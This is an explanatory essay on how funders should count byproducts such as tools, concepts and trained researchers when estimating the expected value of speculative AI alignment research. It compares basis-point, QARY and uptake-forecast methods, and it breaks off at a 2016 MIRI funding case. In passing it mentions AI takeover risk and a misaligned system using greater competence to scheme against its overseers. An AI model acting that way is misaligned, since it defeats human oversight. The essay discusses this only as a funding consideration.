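# Counting byproducts in expected-value estimates of speculative alignment research

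## Speculative agendas, byproducts and expected value

A speculative alignment agenda, also called a moonshot, is a research programme with a low chance of reaching its main goal and a very large payoff if it does. The main goal is the result the funder paid for, such as a proof or a training method that would make advanced AI safe. Most moonshots will fail, but a failed one may still produce useful byproducts, such as software, an idea that other researchers take up, people trained on the job, or the knowledge that a certain approach does not work. Funders who estimate a moonshot's value have to decide how much to add for these byproducts, and they can easily add too much.

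*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "alignment": getting AI systems to do reliably what people ask of them, keeping deployed systems from making bad social trends worse, and stopping powerful future systems from pursuing ends of their own against human interests. The third, which the paper calls takeover avoidance, is the relevant one here because most moonshots aim to prevent takeover.

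### Three agendas, and why anyone pays for them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, seeks mechanistic explanations of why neural networks behave as they do, which it would use to detect misalignment and train it away. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director, Paul Christiano, puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals at about 10%.

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its director, Nora Ammann, writes in the thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the programme set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was supposed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

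LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building a "Scientist AI" that predicts events and has no goals of its own. It started with $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero announced a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training would be very unlikely to turn such a predictor into a dangerous system. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or more capable agents that someone might build on top of the predictor.

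Christiano thinks work like this is worth funding even though safer projects are available, because those projects might not be enough. He sorts most current alignment research into work on how training shapes a model's behaviour, work on blocking malicious behaviour, and work on detecting misalignment. He thinks the methods within each of the first two groups are likely to fail together if they fail at all, and that detection is of limited use to people who have no good response to what they detect. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In that case the world would need a different approach, and he would rather someone had already started on one.

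Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, reasoned similarly. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025), backed by roughly $40 million, listed "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" among 21 research areas because the approaches then under discussion might all be insufficient. It still set a high bar for that area and advised applicants who had a choice to pick another.

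### Expected value and its unit

The argument rests on expected value, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The outcomes must be mutually exclusive, and their probabilities must add up to one. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates expected value with two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, the funder regards them as equally promising. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the organization would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough.

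In a caveat to the example, Coefficient Giving says it suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. It treats this as a practical reason to sometimes favour lower-risk grants over riskier ones with higher estimated value.

AI safety aims to make one enormous catastrophe less likely, which is awkward to measure in lives saved. The usual unit is the basis point (bp), one hundredth of a percentage point of catastrophe risk removed. Basis points measure absolute reductions, which are easily confused with relative ones. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce risk by "a couple percent", and gives as an example a cut from 20% to 19.6%. That cut removes 2% of the risk, which is 0.4 percentage points, or 40 bp, in absolute terms.

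A project's value in basis points also depends on what other risks exist. In the discussion under Linch Zhang's *.01% Fund* (2022), a proposal for a fund that would buy risk reduction by the basis point, one commenter imagines a project that removes a 1% risk. If there are no other risks, the project is worth 100 bp. If the world also faces a separate 99% risk, total risk falls only from 99.01% to 99%, and the same project is worth 1 bp. Comparing two agendas in basis points therefore makes sense only if both estimates assume the same background risk.

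### What an agenda can leave behind

In Coefficient Giving's example, the failed branch is worth exactly zero, which keeps the multiplication simple, but real failures are less clear-cut. Coefficient Giving also funded work on gene drives, a genetic technique for suppressing the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and reports that its funding has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. This is a partial outcome, meaning any result between full success and nothing, including a weaker version of the main goal.

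A byproduct is anything useful that an agenda produces other than its main goal. Byproducts are easily confused with partial outcomes, which are mutually exclusive ways the whole programme can turn out. A single outcome can include several byproducts.

ARC's current position shows both. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the plan, lists what the full method would need:

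- estimators that predict a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on samples;
- tools that spot structure as training builds it into the weights and feed it to the estimators;
- a way to handle real-world inputs;
- a definition of the behaviour to aim for;
- optionally, a detector for outputs that look good for the wrong reasons.

The estimators are the furthest along. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network on random inputs. Averaged over random weights, it is more efficient than sampling. The researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem for the structure-spotting tools. Nobody has managed to state the hope behind the detector as a precise mathematical conjecture. If ARC closed tomorrow, the result would be a partial outcome that included a tool (the algorithm), a concept (the principle that such an estimator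 should always be able to match sampling) and a group of people who know how to work on these problems.

Negative results should also count as byproducts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists among Google DeepMind's outputs a report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's internal activity into readable features. The team that wrote the report made the method a lower priority.

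For the purpose of estimating an agenda's worth, papers, tools and researcher-years are intermediate outputs, which matter only because they may lead to something of final value, here a lower risk of catastrophe. It can be unclear whether an output raises or lowers that final value, and a count of papers or downloads would be the same either way. Jha and colleagues give the example of research that makes language models state fewer falsehoods. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome it, but someone worried about AI takeover may object because it makes AI systems more competent and could help a misaligned one scheme against its overseers.

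### The difference the grant makes

Value also has to mean the difference between the world with the grant and the world without it. In basis points:

value of the grant = risk without the grant − risk with the grant

A commenter on Zhang's earlier question, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), sets up the same subtraction for the whole existential-risk research community, then asks how many researchers would have worked on the subject without the money.

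ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was going to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI systems that could use its mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had called off the selection of that team because frontier models were improving so fast that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive "by default". The capabilities were still as useful, but ARIA's money would make less difference to their arrival. According to Ammann, the £18 million earmarked for that work went into the programme's toolkit instead, so an intermediate output of the original plan now makes up much of the new one.

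The subtraction applies equally to byproducts and main goals. If a researcher would have entered the field a year later without the grant, the estimate should credit the grant with only one year of that person's work. If another group would have written much the same software, the grant's contribution is the delay it avoided and whatever its own version does better. Credit also depends on other funders. Karnofsky warned that a grantmaker who pays for something that suits another funder may only be moving a little faster than that funder would have, or may be picking up a project that the other turned down for good reasons.

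### An invented agenda

A made-up case helps to keep the arithmetic in view. Suppose a programme costs $20 million and has a 2% chance of reaching its main goal, and that success would remove 500 bp of catastrophe risk, for instance by cutting it from 20% to 15%. All these numbers are differences against a world without the grant. The main goal then contributes

2% × 500 bp = 10 bp

at a price of $2 million per basis point. The programme may also leave behind a tool, a concept and some trained researchers.

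The figures are invented, and they are generous. The budget is realistic enough, at two thirds of what LawZero had at its launch, but the price per basis point is unrealistically low. Zhang assumed in his proposal that a basis point would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, which is 50 to 500 times the price in the example. The comparison is loose, because he later called his range off-the-cuff and "very not robust", and his fund was mainly for areas other than AI safety. Still, the example is not evidence that moonshots are cheap. It uses round numbers for simplicity, and dividing every value in it by a hundred would not change the logic.

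Suppose an analyst at the funder wants to count the byproducts too. For each one, she estimates how far risk would fall if the programme produced only that byproduct. Her estimates are 2 bp for the tool, 1 bp for the concept and 2 bp for the researchers. She lists them below the figure for the main goal and adds up the column.

| Item | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | 2% × 500 bp | 10 bp |
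| Tool | valued alone | 2 bp |
| Concept | valued alone | 1 bp |
| Trained researchers | valued alone | 2 bp |
| Total | | 15 bp |

The agenda now looks 50% better, and its cost has dropped from $2 million to about $1.3 million per basis point. That difference can decide a grant, since a funder with a limit of $1.5 million per basis point would reject the programme at 10 bp and approve it at 15 bp.

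Something is wrong with the total, even though the addition is correct and each line may be a fair answer to the question the analyst asked.

A funder can estimate the value of an agenda in at least four ways. It can count only the main goal, enter 10 bp and treat anything else as a bonus. It can ignore the main goal and count things that are easier to observe, such as researchers trained and tools that other groups adopt. It can add the byproducts to the main estimate as separate benefits, as the analyst did. Or it can list the possible outcomes, from harm to full success, and value each by its effect on final risk.

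The choice between them depends on facts about the byproducts that the analyst never had to consider. These include whether the researchers would deliver much of the same benefit without the tool, whether the tool would still be useful if the main idea turned out to be mistaken or would fail for the same reason, and whether anyone chooses differently after learning that the agenda failed. Because AI is changing quickly, it also matters how many years the software and the skills stay useful. Her 2, 1 and 2 are guesses about small effects that nobody has measured, and it is unclear how far a careful funder should mark them down before adding them.

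## Counting only the main goal

The quickest way to fix the analyst's column is to delete the three byproduct lines, which brings the agenda back to 10 bp. This is crude, but there is a good case for it, which starts from the uneven success of philanthropy.

### A few very large successes

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail for the sake of a few that succeed enormously. Karnofsky argued for it in the 2016 Open Philanthropy post in which he accepted failure rates above 90%, calling high-risk philanthropy a "hits business" like venture capital. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky thought a portfolio containing one such project and many failures would probably still do very well per dollar.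 He acknowledged that survivorship bias might make the comparison look too favorable, since it is unclear how many projects failed for each success.

If success is that uneven, the most important thing to know about a proposal is how good its best case would be. Karnofsky suggested using the best plausible case as a proxy for importance and the worst plausible case as a guide to how cautious to be. He offered this as an approximation, because ideally a funder would assign a probability to every imaginable outcome. It leaves out the outcomes between the two extremes, which include most byproducts.

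Coefficient Giving now describes its expectations more mildly. It expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. Few moonshots can belong to the middle group if only their main goals count. Counted this way, the invented agenda will remove either 500 bp or nothing, and neither is close to the expected 10 bp. Coefficient Giving also says it aims for projects where "even partial success could be highly valuable", which would be irrelevant to a funder that counted only the main goal.

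### Padding and precision

Leaving byproducts out also protects the funder from padded proposals. To inflate the main term, an applicant has to argue for a higher chance of success or a bigger payoff, and reviewers can challenge both. Byproducts are easier to add because almost any research programme trains people and produces some software. Applicants also rarely count the loss from researchers who would have done better work elsewhere.

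Suppose a much weaker programme has a 0.1% chance of the same 500 bp success, so its main goal is worth 0.5 bp in expectation. If its author copies the analyst's three byproduct lines, which come to 5 bp, the total rises to 5.5 bp and the proposal looks eleven times as good, though the research is no more promising.

Another argument for counting only the main goal is that the estimate of its success is imprecise. The analyst cannot tell a 2% chance of success from a 1% or 3% chance, and an error of one percentage point changes the main term by 5 bp, as much as her three byproducts combined. Her time is therefore better spent on refining the 2%. This is a good reason to work on that estimate first, but a weaker reason to set byproducts to zero. The 2% may be too high or too low, whereas zero is almost certainly too low for a programme that will produce something useful and do no harm.

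### The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares charitable causes, released software in 2023 that comes close to counting only the main goal. Its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model estimates how much good a project in global health, animal welfare or existential risk reduction does per $1,000. Users enter a range of values for each input. The model then runs 150,000 simulations, each of which draws a value for every input independently from its range.

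Each run randomly determines whether certain critical events go well. If they do, the run records the project's full calculated value, and otherwise it records zero or a negative value. The designers chose this all-or-nothing method over reducing every result by the chance of failure. Both methods give the same average, but all-or-nothing runs also show how likely a project is to achieve nothing, which some funders care about as well as the average.

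Projects on existential risk have to pass a second test. A project that lowers the risk gets credit only in runs where humanity would have suffered a catastrophe without the project and escapes it with the project. If no catastrophe was coming, or if one happens anyway, the project's value in that run is zero, even though it changed the odds. When a project prevents extinction, its value is the years of human life that follow, counted by default over the next thousand years.

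The model came with template projects, including an "AI Misalignment Megaproject" costing more than $8 billion. By default it had a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it had an effect, there was a 70% chance that the effect was good and a 30% chance that it was bad:

| Effect on risk | Working | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.3% |
| Lower risk | 2.7% × 70% | 1.89% |
| Higher risk | 2.7% × 30% | 0.81% |

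The default harm was 30% as large as the benefit would have been. If B is the benefit of success, the expected benefit is therefore

1.89% × B − 0.81% × 0.3B ≈ 1.65% × B

so the chance of backfiring takes away about an eighth of what the project would otherwise be worth. The model does count one kind of unintended result, then, but only the harmful kind. A megaproject that failed to change the risk directly and left behind an excellent tool would fall in the 97.3%. Because of the second test, the share of runs with no effect is higher still, at more than 99.6%.

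Rethink Priorities told readers to put very little trust in these default values. The team had hoped to base them on the best evidence and expert opinion, but could not reach a consensus. The template for a small AI project had a much smaller payoff than the megaproject, between 0.01 and 0.55 bp, but a better chance of having some effect. A commenter on the announcement objected that a larger project should be less likely to do nothing. One of the developers agreed and said the team would probably update some of the templates soon.

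No later estimates directly replace the 2023 percentages. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model, which scores existing grantmaking funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, instead of template projects. It scores funds that work on catastrophic risk by the expected years of life they save by mitigating catastrophes. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the model omits any indirect or downstream effects of a project, which Rethink Priorities plans to add later in 2026. It also omits work to increase the number of people in priority causes.

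The newer model also lets users be averse to risk. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that a risk-averse setting can penalize a fund for its chance of having no impact. If byproducts are left out, the funder then not only misses their value but also penalizes a moonshot for failures that still produced byproducts, as if those failures had no impact.

### Research without byproducts

The 2023 model's separate module for research projects covers only research meant to improve work in global health and animal welfare. Anyone evaluating an alignment agenda therefore has to enter it as a direct intervention, even though the research module might seem the better place to count byproducts.

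Extending the module to AI safety would not help much, because the module values research by the money it redirects. If a project finds an intervention that does more good per dollar than an existing one, and a funder switches to it, the research gets credit for the extra good done by the money that moved, minus the good that the research budget could have done if spent directly. Research that finds nothing or that everyone ignores gets no credit, even if the researchers learned a great deal.

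When a commenter argued that no project has an effect of exactly zero, Rethink Priorities replied that side effects matter but are hard to predict or much smaller than the main effect, and that including them would add noise without meaningfully changing the results. Another commenter wanted the model to include the longer-run effects of cash transfers and animal welfare campaigns. This time Rethink Priorities replied that the choice of side effects to model "may determine the ultimate value we get out".

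The two replies are hard to combine, because if side effects are too small to change the results, it cannot matter much which of them the model includes. But each reply may be right about a different sort of project. Paying salaries is a trivial side effect of a project that might prevent extinction, while the long-run growth that follows a cash transfer could be as large as the transfer's immediate benefit. Whether byproducts are negligible therefore depends on the size of the main effect, which may be small for a moonshot once it is multiplied by the chance of success.

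The model is also too noisy over long time horizons. 150,000 runs are too few to settle whether an existential-risk project does good or harm on average, and the answer changes sign from one set of runs to the next. One commenter suggested that this is because, if a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, it will have an effect in only one or two of those runs. The average becomes stable only after billions of runs. A small correction for byproducts would be pointless in a calculation that unstable. The analyst's multiplication doesn't have this problem, because 2% of 500 bp is always 10 bp and her uncertainty comes entirely from the inputs.

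### When the shortcut fails

Suppose the analyst now counts the invented agenda's partial outcomes more fully, removing overlaps and weighting each outcome by its probability, and gets a total of 3.5 bp. The main goal's expected value is still almost three times as large. Fifty such programmes would produce, on average, one success worth 500 bp and partial outcomes worth 175 bp, so most of the value would come from the one success, as Karnofsky would expect.

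Even so, counting only the main goal misses about a quarter of the total, which is enough to affect a decision. Including the partial outcomes lowers the programme's cost from $2 million to about $1.48 million per basis point, just under the $1.5 million limit of the funder that would have rejected it at 10 bp. A small allowance for harm would push the cost back over that limit.

The partial outcomes matter more as the chance of success falls. They equal the main goal when

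p × 500 bp = 3.5 bp, so p = 0.7%

| Chance of success | Main goal | Partial outcomes | Share of total left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 bp | 3.5 bp | 7% |
| 2% | 10 bp | 3.5 bp | 26% |
| 0.7% | 3.5 bp | 3.5 bp | 50% |
| 0.2% | 1 bp | 3.5 bp | 78% |

Christiano gives ARC a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. If the other figures stayed the same, counting only the main goal would miss little of the value at that probability, but most of it at 0.2%. The shortcut is therefore safest for the least speculative agendas. This is a problem because its best defence comes from hits-based giving, which is meant for speculative projects. The temptation to pad the list of byproducts is also strongest at the bottom of the table, where counting them, honestly or not, changes the estimate most.

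The table holds the payoff and the partial outcomes fixed, but both can vary in practice. A programme with a 0.7% chance of removing 1,500 bp would have a main term of 10.5 bp, and the shortcut would work about as well as it does for the original example. The partial outcomes could also shrink along with the chance of success. A programme that is unlikely to succeed because nobody knows how to begin may produce little, while one that looks hopeless only at the last step may still produce nearly all of its tools.

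The shortcut also misses more when the funder words the main goal narrowly. Coefficient Giving lists among its successes its support, from 2017, for David Baker's protein design lab at the University of Washington. It thought that applying AI to protein structure could lead to new ways of making vaccines and therapeutics. Its account of the results is mostly about the software tools ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, which helped Baker win a Nobel Prize in 2024. If the funder had counted only "a new vaccine" as the main goal, its estimate would have valued those tools at zero.

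Ignoring byproducts does not change the ranking of competing agendas if their byproducts are worth about the same per dollar. It can change the ranking when the agendas' main terms are close but their byproducts differ substantially. Suppose a second $20 million programme has a 2.4% chance of the same 500 bp success, but its team works in secret and will publish nothing unless it finishes the whole proof. The second programme wins by 12 bp to 10 bp if only the main goals are counted. If it really would leave no byproducts, the first programme wins by 13.5 bp to 12 bp once byproducts are included.

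The same reversal happens whenever the second programme's chance of success is between 2% and 2.7%. Nobody can estimate a speculative programme's chances that precisely. A funder that compared only the main goals would be relying on a difference too small to measure. It would also be ignoring the difference in byproducts, which it could check by asking each team what it plans to publish.

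## Counting researchers and adopted outputs instead of the goal

A funder can later check whether a team published what it planned to, but checking an estimate of the team's chance of success is much harder. If the invented agenda fails, the funder will learn almost nothing about whether the 2% estimate was right, because a programme with a 2% chance fails 98% of the time and one with a 0.2% chance fails 99.8%. Even success would leave the size of the payoff uncertain, since nobody could observe whether the risk would have been 500 basis points higher without the grant.

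Some evaluators estimate how much research a programme adds, or how likely other groups are to adopt its results, and leave catastrophe risk out of the calculation. A funder can count researchers and adopted tools within a few years and use those counts to correct its next estimate.

### The quality-adjusted research year

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, commissioned models to compare programmes that draw people into AI safety research, such as courses, prizes and workshops. The models count quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model.

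The modellers considered using basis points, which they thought would make programmes easier to compare but would require strong assumptions about how extra research lowers risk. It is easier to find evidence on how many people a programme reaches and what they go on to study.

Other kinds of research count for more or less than one QARY a year, according to three weights:

- **Researcher type.** A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1.
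- **Ability.** The average machine learning researcher counts as 1.
- **Relevance.** Adversarial robustness counts as 1. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, counts as 10. Topics that CAIS considers of little use for safety can count as 0.

The total for one person is

QARYs = type × ability × sum over career years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

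A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it, the same subtraction used for risk.

One of the modellers' own examples is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each of whom has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Without the programme they would work on topics with a relevance of 0. With it, they work on adversarial robustness from their graduation in two years' time until 60 years from now. If ability is average and the last three factors are all set to 1, each student adds

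2% × 58 years = 1.16 QARYs

so the programme adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

The full models produced these estimates, among others:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
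| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Baseline: funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The last row shows the alternative of paying a scientist directly. The modellers assumed that this scientist has ten times the average ability and moves from a topic with a relevance of 0 to trojans research, which has a relevance of 10. One year of this work comes to 100 QARYs, or 84 after small adjustments for timing and productivity.

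CAIS's modellers offered the results as a starting point for discussion, and some of them are hard to believe. For example, the social event would have to add about half a QARY for each of its roughly 300 attendees. The modellers thought socials were much harder to scale up than workshops or prizes, so they did not conclude that CAIS should hold only socials.

### How much depends on the weights

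The Trojan Detection Challenge shows how far the weights can move an estimate. A simple count of participants gave 120 QARYs. The estimate fell to 45 when the modellers adjusted for the many engineers among them, then rose to 360 when they weighted for the topic's relevance. Adjustments for productivity, people leaving the field and a 20% yearly discount on future research brought it down to 26.

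The modellers also tried a hypothetical version of the prize that offered $15,000 less in awards and changed the topic to power aversion, which they gave a relevance of 100. The estimate rose from 26 to 490 QARYs. They acknowledged that plausible views about relevance could change a programme's impact by a factor of more than a thousand. They estimated what participants worked on before and after a programme by asking practitioners, which they called "not a robust method". They recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

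Modellers could use a control group to find out how many people changed topic, but not whether one topic is worth ten times as much as another. That is a judgement about which research does more to make AI safe, so the relevance weight brings back much of the uncertainty they hoped to avoid by not using basis points.

The invented agenda has the same problem. Suppose it trains 20 people who each do ten more years of safety research than they otherwise would have, and ignore discounting throughout. If every weight is 1, the agenda adds 200 QARYs, or 10 per $1 million. The baseline scientist adds 200 per $1 million, so the agenda looks one-twentieth as cost-effective. But if the analyst gives the 20 people the same weights as that scientist, 10 for ability and 10 for relevance, they add 20,000 QARYs, or 1,000 per $1 million, and the agenda looks five times as cost-effective as the baseline.

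Neither figure depends directly on the 2% chance of success. An agenda with no chance of success would get the same score for training the same people, unless the analyst rated their work as less relevant for that reason.

The modellers also listed factors that their models leave out and that might be crucial: interactions between programmes, threshold effects, diffuse effects and the benefits of learning. Threshold effects are especially important for a moonshot, because nine tenths of a proof may provide much less than nine tenths of its protection, whereas nine years of work in QARYs are always worth nine tenths of ten equally good ones. The most likely byproducts of a failed agenda include a concept that slightly improves the thinking of hundreds of researchers (a diffuse effect) and knowledge of why the approach failed (a benefit of learning), and the models would miss both. The models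 also give no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists.

A unit based on human labour may also stop being useful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers could do as much research as 2 million to 200 million human researchers. Twenty more people would then add very little to the world's research capacity, though they might still be valuable for deciding what the AI systems should work on.

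### Forecasting whether anyone will use the work

Another approach is to count outputs that other people adopt. In August 2026 FutureSearch, which makes AI forecasting software, applied this approach to 18 AI safety proposals seeking funding. The company's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* explains that the software estimated each proposal's chance of "uptake", which means that by the end of 2028 a named outsider takes a publicly documented action that requires significant resources and relies on the project's new work. A passing citation does not count. The employee who presented the results to donors disclosed that he works for FutureSearch, so the exercise is also an advertisement for the software.

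The software made separate forecasts for each proposal if the donor gives nothing, part of the amount sought, or all of it. The difference between the first and last forecasts is the estimated effect of a full donation. If the donor gives nothing, the project may still get money from other donors.

Three of the proposals were for theory-heavy alignment research. Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, wants to find out how to build a powerful model of the world in a symbolic language that people can read, with no AI agent attached. He writes in *Research Agenda* that people could use such a model to find a way out of the danger from advanced AI. Abram Demski studies when an AI system that can modify itself or build a successor would preserve its safety properties. Timaeus studies how training shapes the inner workings of neural networks.

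| Agenda | Outside adopters needed | Full donation | Chance with nothing | Chance with part | Chance with all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | 1 | $200,000 | 21% | 29% | 34% | 13 points |
| Demski | 2 | $144,000 | 22% | 28% | 33% | 11 points |
| Timaeus | 2 | $589,000 | 46% | 47% | 49% | 3 points |

Timaeus has the best chance of uptake but gains least from a donation. According to FutureSearch, it has merged into Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in base funding and $52 million more that depends on hiring and computing needs. Another $589,000 would be less than 0.4% of the total. The small difference reflects how little Timaeus needs this donor, not a low opinion of the research.

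For a donor, the most useful feature of the forecasts is that they address what the money changes. This is also hard to get right, because a grant can be evidence of quality as well as a cause of success. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* illustrates the problem with a question about a pause on training frontier AI. The AI model Claude Opus 5 estimated a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion if Congress passed a pause, and an 8% chance if it did not. It reasoned that Congress would probably act so quickly only after some great shock, which would also make heavy damage more likely, and did not think the pause itself would cause disasters.

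To avoid this, FutureSearch tells its software to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical in which other funders can react. The company says the method is based on practice and has no grounding in theory.

AI systems have become good at forecasting in general. In July 2026 the team behind ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people who have excellent forecasting records, reported that it could not statistically distinguish several systems from those people. But a good record on ordinary questions does not show that a system can estimate the effect of a donation. A donor can choose only one amount, so we can check at most one of the three forecasts for each proposal and can never check the difference between them.

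FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to an ordinary Claude agent. For a campaign to recruit members of parliament, the agent put the chance of uptake without a donation at 55%, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's software. For a project on verifying how developers train AI, the agent's estimate was 28% and the software's was 11%. These gaps are bigger than the estimated effect of a full donation for 10 of the 18 proposals. Subtracting the estimate without a donation from the estimate with one may cancel some of the error, if the forecaster is equally over-optimistic at every funding level.

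### Adoption is not benefit

FutureSearch accepts that uptake differs from impact but treats it as a sign that the community finds the work valuable. That sign can be misleading. Its forecast for Transluce, a lab that makes tools for examining AI systems, required two frontier labs or government institutes to document their use of the tools in official evaluations. According to FutureSearch, many already use them privately, which would not count. It expects a donation to raise the chance of uptake mainly by helping Transluce promote stricter disclosure norms, so that existing users say publicly what they are using. Better disclosure may be worth funding, but it could satisfy the forecast's requirement without Transluce's tools gaining any new users.

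Demski's work could fail the test and still be useful. In *Understanding Trust*, his funding proposal, he writes that research this abstract often takes decades to reach concrete applications, though AI might speed it up, and the forecasts stop at the end of 2028. He also mentored four people through the project in 2025, and *Understanding Trust project update* reports that two became co-authors of his paper. The uptake question covers only adoption of the research, so it leaves out the mentees, whom a count of QARYs would include. Using both measures together would count some of the benefit twice, because the benefits of the people and the paper overlap.

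A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how much adoption there is. The question about Demski's results requires two groups to adopt them, so the answer is no if only one group does, even if it builds its whole programme on them, and yes if two groups, or twenty, make modest use of them. Ruthenis needs only one adopter, so his 34% and Demski's 33% are for different thresholds.

Statisticians call a short-run measure that stands in for a long-run outcome a surrogate. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the standard condition for a valid surrogate, which dates from 1989. Among otherwise similar cases with the same surrogate value, the final outcome must be statistically independent of treatment. For research grants, this would mean that two agendas with equal uptake could not differ in their effect on risk. Moonshots clearly break this condition, because a finished proof that makes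 advanced AI safe and a handy piece of software could each attract two adopters but have very different effects on risk.

A surrogate can even improve while the goal gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. The same could happen if companies widely adopt research that makes language models state fewer falsehoods, but the research also makes misaligned systems more competent.

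### Setting an exchange rate

The analyst cannot directly add 200 QARYs, or a 13-point increase in the chance of uptake, to the 10 bp from the main goal. CAIS's modellers anticipated this problem and suggested either estimating how QARYs affect later outcomes, possibly including catastrophe risk, or setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a similar method at some online companies, which estimate the long-run effect of a change by multiplying its short-run effect by a conversion factor. A company can later compare the estimate with what its users did. AI safety has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate the factor, so a funder has to assume one.

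An assumed rate can still be useful if the funder states it openly. Suppose that every doubling of all the safety research done so far cuts catastrophe risk by 5% of its current level, that researchers have put in 15,000 years of work up to now, and that the risk is 20%, or 2,000 bp. The invented agenda's 200 extra years are about 0.019 of a doubling, so they remove

0.019 × 5% × 2,000 bp ≈ 2 bp

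which happens to match the analyst's guess for the trained researchers. The implied rate is about 0.01 bp per researcher-year. Nobody has measured the 5%, and if it were 1% the researchers would be worth only 0.4 bp. But a critic of the 2 bp can now say which assumption is wrong.

Stating a rate also exposes mistakes elsewhere. At 0.01 bp per QARY, the 150 QARYs credited to the $5,200 social event would be worth 1.5 bp. Seven such events, costing $36,400, would be worth slightly more than the main goal of the $20 million agenda, which hardly anyone would accept. Either the event produced far fewer than 150 QARYs, or a QARY with all its weights is worth much less than an ordinary year of research. The analyst should find out which before she uses the rate again.

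For uptake, the rate is the number of basis points (bp) that adoption would remove. Suppose the grant makes other groups 40 percentage points more likely to adopt the agenda's tool, and adoption would remove 5 bp. The tool is then worth 40% × 5 bp = 2 bp. Forecasting software can help estimate the 40%, but the funder still has to judge the 5 bp, which should depend on how many groups adopt the tool and what they do with it.

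Converting the researchers and the tool into basis points requires the kind of estimate that this approach was supposed to avoid, so an analyst who has done it has no reason to leave out the main goal. She can put all three in the same column, but she still has to decide whether to add them up.

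## Listing byproducts as separate benefits

One option is for the funder to give each byproduct its own entry and justification, so that anyone can see what the grant is supposed to buy. The main argument for this is that byproducts influence funders' decisions anyway, and combining them into one figure makes them harder to dispute. A critic who thinks the invented agenda's trainees would have entered the field without it can remove the 2 bp for researchers and keep the other entries. If she saw only a total of 15 bp, she would not know how much to subtract.

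### A grant despite doubts about the research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. In 2016 its main research agenda was Agent Foundations, which covered mathematical problems such as how to assign sensible probabilities to statements that would take too long to prove. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers.

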